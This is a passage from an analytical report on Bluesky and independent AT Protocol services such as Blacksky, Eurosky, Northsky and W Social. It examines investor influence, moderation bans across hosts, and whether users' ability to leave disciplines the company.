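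Some of the pressure over Threads affected small servers instead of Meta. Fedi Garden, a directory that helps newcomers choose a server, decided to list only servers that block Threads, according to We Distribute's *Fedi Garden to Instance Admins*. The directory's operator objected to Meta's part in reported massacres, but did not ask anyone to cut off servers that stayed connected to Threads. Meta does not need to be listed, but a volunteer whose server depends on the directory for new members may either comply or leave and look for members elsewhere. Users who dislike their server's decision can move to another, though on Mastodon they have to leave their old posts behind.

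## Bluesky and its independent hosts from 2023 to 2026

Unlike Meta, which connected Threads to a network that other people had built, Bluesky Social PBC built its own while treating itself as a possible future adversary. Fortune (2025) describes this idea as a long-held mantra. When asked in 2023 what would happen if Bluesky turned against its users, Paul Frazee, the chief technology officer, imagined them rushing to a new service called Freesky. In a statement that Blaze reposted on a forum, a team member asked people not to base their trust in the protocol on the staff or their record, and said it should be useful "even if Bluesky and the team adopt the worst of intentions".

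Freesky would have had to start almost from nothing in 2023, because Bluesky was in a private test and ran every host. Outsiders could not connect their own hosts until early 2024.

### Investors and a new chief executive

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Directors can therefore turn down a profitable plan that conflicts with that purpose. But this status gives users no vote and no right to sue, so much depends on who owns and runs the company.

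In October 2024 Bluesky raised 15 million dollars from a group led by Blockchain Capital. *Bluesky Announces Series A to Grow Network of 13M+ Users* reports that the company promised not to "hyperfinancialize the social experience" with tokens or crypto trading. A group led by Bain Capital Crypto invested another 100 million dollars in April 2025. Bluesky (2026) announced this only on 19 March 2026, saying that the money would not compromise its "mission and values". For eleven months, people trying to judge the company's incentives did not know about an investment more than six times the size of the previous one.

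Jay Graber, the founding chief executive, had stepped down ten days before the announcement (The Next Web, *Bluesky raises $100M Series B as new CEO takes charge*, 2026) and become chief innovation officer. Her interim replacement, Toni Schneider, had run Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, and was a partner at the venture capital firm True Ventures. Both firms had invested in Bluesky (MediaPost, *Bluesky's Jay Graber Steps Down As CEO*). Schneider was supposed to lead the search for a permanent chief executive, heise online reported, but he took the job himself in July (Moon, *Bluesky has an official CEO again*, 2026).

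WordPress is open software that anyone can host, so Schneider knows how to run a business whose customers can take their websites elsewhere. He also comes from a firm that expects a return on its money. The largest group of questions he answered from developers and users in August was about how to make money from an open protocol, according to AT Protocol's *Not Just Us* (2026).

Bluesky still had no advertising income in October 2026, so its record so far is a poor guide to its later conduct. In Clark and colleagues' game, an operator gives way when keeping a user is worth more to it than making an unpopular change. A company that sells no adverts gains little from changes that annoy users, and investors who are waiting for growth want it to keep every user it can. Once Bluesky has a way to earn money from each user, it will be less willing to give way to the same complaint.

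How Bluesky hands out .bsky names will test the company's promises. It has applied to run .bsky as an internet suffix, like .com, and the application became public in October. Sizov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that approval would take 18 to 24 months and that Bluesky does not plan to sell the names. Its chief operating officer, Rose Wang, said people should own their presence online instead of renting it from a platform that can take it away. Bluesky has not decided how it would distribute the names, so nobody yet knows on what terms a user who leaves could keep one.

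### How Blacksky became independent piece by piece

In May 2023 Rudy Fraser started Blacksky as a feed for Black users, many of whom were unhappy with how Bluesky moderated racism. A feed selects posts from the network, and at first Blacksky relied on Bluesky for everything else. According to marisa, in *Blacksky Isn’t Just Another Bluesky. Here’s the Difference*, the community wanted more control over its moderation and governance as it grew, so the team built its own infrastructure.

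By the summer of 2025 Blacksky had a moderation service, a relay and an app, and in August it opened its account host. Fraser's team initially required newcomers to have an invitation code, to keep out troublemakers. The team wrote its own version of the relay and host software so it does not have to wait for Bluesky to make fixes or improvements. Donations pay for much of this. In a comment that New Public published, the team said it ran the relay to "stay independent of Bluesky's stack".

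According to participants in a March 2026 forum discussion started by Kye, Blacksky's main feed carries only posts by Black users, whichever host they use. They also say that other people can have an account on Blacksky's host for a small subscription, and that the team takes newcomers at their word and asks for proof only if given a reason to doubt them.

Members also propose and vote on policies and features in a People's Assembly. Many of Blacksky's moderation labels came from the assembly, as did settings that let people limit their contact with AI features. If the team treats those votes as binding, Blacksky's members have what Frey and Schneider call effective voice, which Bluesky's users lack.

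Blacksky says it serves more than 3 million people. Its team said it reached an earlier figure of 2 million by adding subscribers to its feeds and subscribers to its moderation service, a method that may count some people twice. Many of these people presumably read Blacksky's feeds in Bluesky's app and would lose access if Bluesky stopped showing the feeds there. The figure is therefore a better measure of Blacksky's appeal than of how many people could carry on without Bluesky.

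### What hosting at Blacksky did for Link

On 5 October 2025, a well-known poster called Link found that he could no longer see his own posts. He had moved his account to Blacksky's host and had broken none of its rules.

Arguments over moderation had been heated the week before. Bluesky had recently banned or suspended several people for mocking the murder of the right-wing activist Charlie Kirk on 10 September. Users were also pressing Graber to ban the journalist Jesse Singal, whose writing about transgender people many of them object to. Graber made fun of the demands, then wrote that harassing moderators into banning someone had never worked and that such behaviour had "negative consequences" for society. Link quoted her post and added a photograph of Kirk with a caption that played on that phrase.

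Bluesky's moderators banned Link. About three hours after he wrote to ask why, they replied that the post broke their guidelines, presumably the rule against threats. Link said he had threatened nobody and sent them twelve examples of other people using the same picture as a joke. Someone who did not know the joke could have read the post as a threat to Graber, so the decision was at least arguable. People were surprised that the ban took effect in Blacksky's app.

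*Bluesky, censorship and country-based moderation* explains that the company can delete an account only from a host it owns. For an account elsewhere, it has to act through its own AppView and labels. In Link's case that was enough:

1. Link wrote a post. Blacksky's host stored it and sent it out to the relays.
2. Bluesky's AppView received the post but, because of the ban, did not show it to anyone.
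3. Blacksky's app asked Bluesky's AppView which posts to display, and Link's were missing.

| | During the ban |
|---|---|
| Link's account, posts and contacts | Stayed on Blacksky's host |
| Logging in, reading others and changing settings | Still worked |
| Writing new posts | Still worked, and the posts entered the public stream |
| Reaching readers | Failed in both Bluesky's and Blacksky's apps |
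| Finding out about the ban | He had to ask Bluesky's moderators himself |
| Changing to another host | Possible, but the same apps would still have hidden him |

Frazee called it unfortunate that Link had received no notice, and said Bluesky had not yet finished the feature that would tell people on other hosts about a ban.

Users worked out the cause themselves. In the forum thread *I would like to give an update on "federation" on Bluesky*, one participant thought Blacksky's app was merely applying Bluesky's labels. Another, mcc, had evidence of a bigger problem because the app's requests named only Bluesky's AppView. An app can stop applying another operator's labels by changing its settings, but it needs another index of the network to stop using that operator's AppView. Participants also found Link's profile on a small independent site, which showed that his posts were still available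 to any service that chose to display them.

An independent host therefore protected Link from losing his account. If the account had been on one of Bluesky's own hosts, the company could have removed it, and some suspensions prevent users from moving to another host. Link thought he still had his data only because he had moved earlier.

A month later, Bluesky suspended the writer Sarah Kendzior for 72 hours because she had posted that she wanted to shoot the author of an article (Bluesky, 2025). She was in a weaker position than Link because her posts were on a Bluesky host. *Aligning Profit and People* notes this and guesses that she would now like to move them. Moving would have kept her account out of the company's reach, but as Link had just found out, readers who use Bluesky's app still would not have seen her posts.

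### After Blacksky had its own AppView

Blacksky was developing an AppView in October 2025, and participants in Kye's discussion describe it as running by March 2026. Blacksky could then decide for itself which accounts to show in its app.

Suppose someone in Link's position has 5,000 followers, of whom 4,500 read through Bluesky's app and 500 through Blacksky's. In October 2025, a ban by Bluesky would have cut him off from all 5,000. With its own AppView, Blacksky can keep him visible to the 500. The other 4,500 can also see him again if they log in to Blacksky's app with their existing accounts. This is much easier for them than any move in the models of migration, since they don't have to give up their old app or persuade their friends to come. But each of them has to notice he is gone and care enough to look for him.

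The AppView gives Blacksky more work as well as more freedom. In 2025 it still relied on automated checks for child abuse material, malware and spam that Bluesky buys from a contractor. A service that makes its own decisions about what to show needs its own way of catching these things, however cheap the computers are. (One participant in Kye's discussion had copied the whole network onto a Raspberry Pi with a drive that cost about 1,100 dollars.)

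Blacksky now also lets its users write posts that only the Blacksky community can see, a feature that members had often asked for and that Bluesky's app doesn't offer. Anyone can try the app with a Bluesky account, but people have to move to Blacksky's host to be sure of getting features like this one. In Bourreau and Krämer's model, interoperability weakens people's reasons for joining a smaller service. Private posts give people a new reason to join Blacksky, but they also make the network a little less open, because members who rely on them would lose something by leaving.

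### Northsky, Eurosky and W Social

Three other organisations have followed Blacksky, each with a different owner and purpose.

| | Who runs it | Services of its own | What it still needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacksky | Fraser's team, with donations | Host, relay, AppView, moderation, app | Readers who use Bluesky's app |
| Northsky | A cooperative | Host, with moderation and an AppView planned | An AppView until its own is ready |
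| Eurosky | A Dutch non-profit | Host, relay, AppView, app, copy of the identity directory | Moderation, which it planned to build for itself and others |
| W Social | A Swedish company | Host, app, identity checks | The audience on the wider network |

All four also depend on the identity directory, which Bluesky had not finished handing over by the end of September 2026.

Northsky is the smallest of these hosts. It announced its plans in 2025, aiming to fill what it saw as gaps in Bluesky's moderation. The newsletter *Bluesky Report* pointed out that a host alone could not do this, which is why Northsky planned to add moderation and an AppView in its second phase. Link's ban a few months later confirmed that a host alone was not enough.

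European technology entrepreneurs announced Eurosky in July 2025 as a way to reduce the continent's dependence on American companies, and promised a full set of services for early 2026. It belongs to Stichting Modal, a foundation in The Hague. Eurosky was still mostly a plan in January 2026, but by October it listed its host, relay, AppView and directory copy as live.

Its app, mu, opened on 11 June. Eurosky (2026) says it took a month to build, and it let people edit their posts from the start. In August, the first question to Schneider was when Bluesky would get an edit button, and he answered that it was complicated. A rival that runs its own services can thus try a feature while the dominant operator is still considering it.

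But mu's features don't automatically reach people who use other apps. Eurosky lets newsrooms, universities and other organisations confirm that an account is genuine. According to bskycheck, the resulting marks appear in mu, but Bluesky's app shows only its own, so a French journalist with Eurosky's mark looks unverified to most of her readers.

Some institutions have moved their accounts to become more independent. *Why we moved our Bluesky data to Eurosky* explains that Waag Futurelab, a Dutch institute, moved chiefly to gain more control over its presence on the network. The institute can now choose where its account is hosted, but Bluesky still decides what readers see in Bluesky's app. The Europe Atmosphere campaign seems to recognize this difference, since it asks people first to use mu and then to move their accounts to Eurosky.

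Eurosky's funding is less secure than its software. In June it was still looking for funders and investors. The things it had yet to build included shared moderation, which it had named as its first priority a year earlier. Eurosky hopes to license that service to other European developers. If it succeeds, small hosts could avoid Bluesky's moderation without each training a team.

W Social also presents itself as a European alternative, but it is a business. Elena Rossini, who has investigated its origins, traces it to a video call on 31 October 2025 between the Swedish entrepreneur Ingmar Rentzhog and Anna Zeiter, a data protection specialist from eBay who became W's chief executive. They presented it at the World Economic Forum in Davos less than three months later. New users must show an identity document to prove that they are real and over 18. According to W, a separate app does this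 check, so the social network never learns their names.

Zeiter told a conference in Monaco that W was not a philanthropy and that "we actually want to make money". W plans to share advertising revenue with news organisations, and she has suggested that its data might train European AI models. Its main attraction for newcomers is the network Bluesky built, and Zeiter advertises that they can immediately reach 40 million people through it. Rossini sees a contradiction, because almost none of those people have shown W an identity document.

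In June 2026 the European Commission moved its profiles to W, which surprised people who had expected it to choose a non-profit. *The European Commission falls for openness theater by working with W Social* calls the decision terrible, partly because W had withdrawn its code from public view. The Commission has said that it neither launched nor funds W, according to Creatives Unite's *EU Institutions Back European Rival to X*.

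A closed app makes W harder to inspect and copy, but it does not by itself trap W's users, who can still move their accounts to another host on the same terms as Bluesky's users. More generally, people who leave Bluesky may move to a company with stronger commercial motives than Bluesky has shown so far, and they are better off there only if they can leave again.

### A company that pays for its own replacement

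Bluesky has helped several of these rivals. Newbold has advised Blacksky and Eurosky, and in October 2025 admitted that the company had not made its moderation software easy enough for independent groups to use. Newbold also said Bluesky was considering paying outsiders to adapt or rewrite the software.

In March 2026 Bluesky gave a grant for Hubble, a complete copy of the network's public data. The project belongs to the developer behind microcosm, which had already copied the identity directory (fig, 2026, *Introducing Hubble*). If a host vanishes, its users may be able to recover their posts from this copy.

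The company is also improving the services it runs for others. In August, Bluesky (2026) grouped its relays, data streams and developer tools under the name Bluesky Protocol Services and added a stream that lets developers replay past activity. These changes make it easier to start a new app, but they also give developers who build on Bluesky's relay another reason to stay on good terms with the company.

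Bluesky's help to outsiders would be hard to explain as a response to pressure, because it began when they were too few to threaten the company and it made them stronger. Staff who believe what they say about future adversaries would help in this way, and so would a company that expects to profit from a larger network, whoever builds the apps. Neither motive would oblige later managers to continue the help.

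### What Bluesky conceded and what it refused

Several of Bluesky's decisions can go through the four-part test for discipline.

| Decision | Threat of exit at the time | Likelier explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: bans racial slurs in usernames and apologises | A posting strike, but no other host to go to | Public complaint about an indefensible policy |
| February 2025: restores a protest video it had deleted | None visible | Complaint by a journalist, and the video's news value |
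| 2025: refuses to ban Singal permanently | More than 28,000 signatures on a petition | Its rule of judging conduct on Bluesky only |
| July 2025: announces work with the British government on child safety | People could use other apps | Law |
| September 2025: lets people move back to its hosts | A few thousand active users outside, and new hosts opening | Its own plans and requests from other hosts |
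| From September 2025: gives up the identity directory | Few users outside | Its own plan, published earlier |

The posting strike is the best candidate for a case of users disciplining the company. People who stop posting take away what others come to read, even if they keep their accounts, and Bluesky depended on a small group of enthusiasts at the time. But a filter for slurs takes little work, and hardly anyone inside the company would have defended the use of slurs, so complaints alone could have been enough to get the filter added. The strike also didn't depend on the protocol, because users of a closed network can stop posting too.

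The journalist Marisa Kabas posted an AI-generated video on Bluesky that showed Donald Trump sucking Elon Musk's toes. Someone had played it on screens in an American government building. Bluesky's moderators removed the post as explicit material made without consent. 404 Media reported that they restored it after considering its "newsworthy context". The moderators corrected a mistake when someone pointed it out, as one would expect from the information argument in *Taking Voice Seriously*, and nobody had to threaten to leave.

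The outcome of the petition about Singal is consistent with what the rule f × L > 1 predicts for small exits. At Bluesky's peak in November 2024, almost 1.5 million people posted each day. Even if all 28,000 signatories had been among them and ready to leave, they would have made up less than 2 per cent of those posting. Under the rule, Bluesky would have conceded only if keeping a user was worth more than 50 times what it gained per user by refusing. It did suspend Singal temporarily, but not because of what he had written elsewhere.

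The dispute centers on that rule. *Trump Administration's Arrival on Bluesky Highlights Growing Pains for Open Networks* draws on Erin Kissane's idea of "high-context moderation", which is based partly on what people do outside the network. Many users want this in order to feel safe, but Bluesky prefers to judge only what happens on its own service. Blacksky and Northsky exist largely because of disagreements like this one. They offer their members different moderation but have not changed Bluesky's.

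Governments have had more success than users in constraining Bluesky. In April 2025, it hid some accounts from people in Turkey at the authorities' request. On 10 July, it published its plans for Britain, two weeks before the country's new duties on age checks took effect. In August, it blocked Mississippi rather than comply with the state's age-check law. People who disliked age checks or blocks could turn to another app. If that threat of exit had any influence, it was against these decisions, but Bluesky was evidently more concerned about the law.

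Independent services can still limit what such an order achieves. Bluesky can hide an account from its own app's users in one country, but it can't delete the account from a host it doesn't own or make other apps hide it. A government has to deal with each host and app separately. This helps dissidents, but it also makes sensible rules to protect children harder to enforce.

The new independent hosts probably made Bluesky's existing plan to let people return to its own hosts more urgent. *Bluesky Report* had warned that anyone who joined Northsky could never go back, but it had also found Bluesky open to a change, and very large accounts had presented a real technical obstacle. Blacksky opened its host in August 2025, and Bluesky lifted the restriction in September. That timing fits an explanation based on exit, since Bluesky may have wanted to make sure that people who left could come back.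 But the restriction had also discouraged people from leaving, so a company worried about its new rivals would have had good reason to keep it.

The directory's handover, which also followed an existing plan, failed the test too. The two cases show that Bluesky did most for its rivals when it already wanted to and did not meet the demands it disliked, but they do not prove that pressure was absent.

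### Whether a promise can outlast its makers

Cory Doctorow, who coined the word "enshittification" for the way platforms get worse once their users can't leave, is the best-known critic of relying on Bluesky's good intentions. He argues that no chief executive or board can guarantee what their successors will do. Mike Masnick accepts this in his reply on Techdirt, but he thinks many critics are wrong to treat venture capital as the root of the problem. He blames lock-in instead, and argues that a company can make money by treating its users well on a network where anyone can build. Masnick discloses that he sits on Bluesky's board, in the seat that Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey used to hold. His position gives him a reason to defend the company, which makes his agreement with Doctorow more telling.

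Lemmer-Webber is more worried about the investors. She expects them to be patient at first and to press for worse treatment of users later, and she has seen good people lose control of their organisations in this way. She therefore supports credible exit, which she thinks puts pressure on the company "to stay true as long as it can".

All three therefore want users to be able to leave, whatever they think of the present management. The harder disagreement is about defaults. In Kye's discussion, someone complained that Bluesky had banned them at once for signing up with an email alias, and that its support desk ignored email from aliases. Others replied that only one host had banned them and that they could join another. A third participant objected that ordinary newcomers end up on Bluesky's hosts without knowing what a host is, so a ban by that one company in effect shuts them out of the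 whole network.

A hostile new owner could take advantage of this without changing the protocol. It would inherit nearly all the accounts and keys, and most users would keep using the same app. *Aligning Profit and People* argues that Bluesky can't solve the problem alone, except by driving its users to alternatives such as Blacksky. This understates the company's responsibility, because it could also show newcomers several hosts on equal terms or help everyone set up a recovery key when they join. Either step would reduce Bluesky's control now and so make its promise harder for a successor to break.

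The defenders' best argument is that a working alternative lets a community leave quickly. In October 2025, a community that fell out with Bluesky over a ban could do nothing until somebody had built another AppView, which took Blacksky months. In late 2026, a community with the same complaint can log in to Blacksky or mu that afternoon, even if hardly any of its members have used either app before. Most of an alternative's value comes from being ready before people need it, so counts of how many people use it on an ordinary day will greatly understate that value.

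An independent host must also be able to support everyone who moves to it. If 5 per cent of the network's 1.23 million daily users moved to Eurosky in one week, about 61,500 people would join a host that had 9,701 active users a day in November. Its servers might cope, but it would also need moderators for more than seven times as many people and the money to pay those moderators.

Doctorow has meanwhile taken the precaution of running his own host, and fig used him as the example of this when listing the places where accounts can live. A future owner of Bluesky could not delete his account or stop him from moving it, but could still hide it from everyone who uses Bluesky's app.
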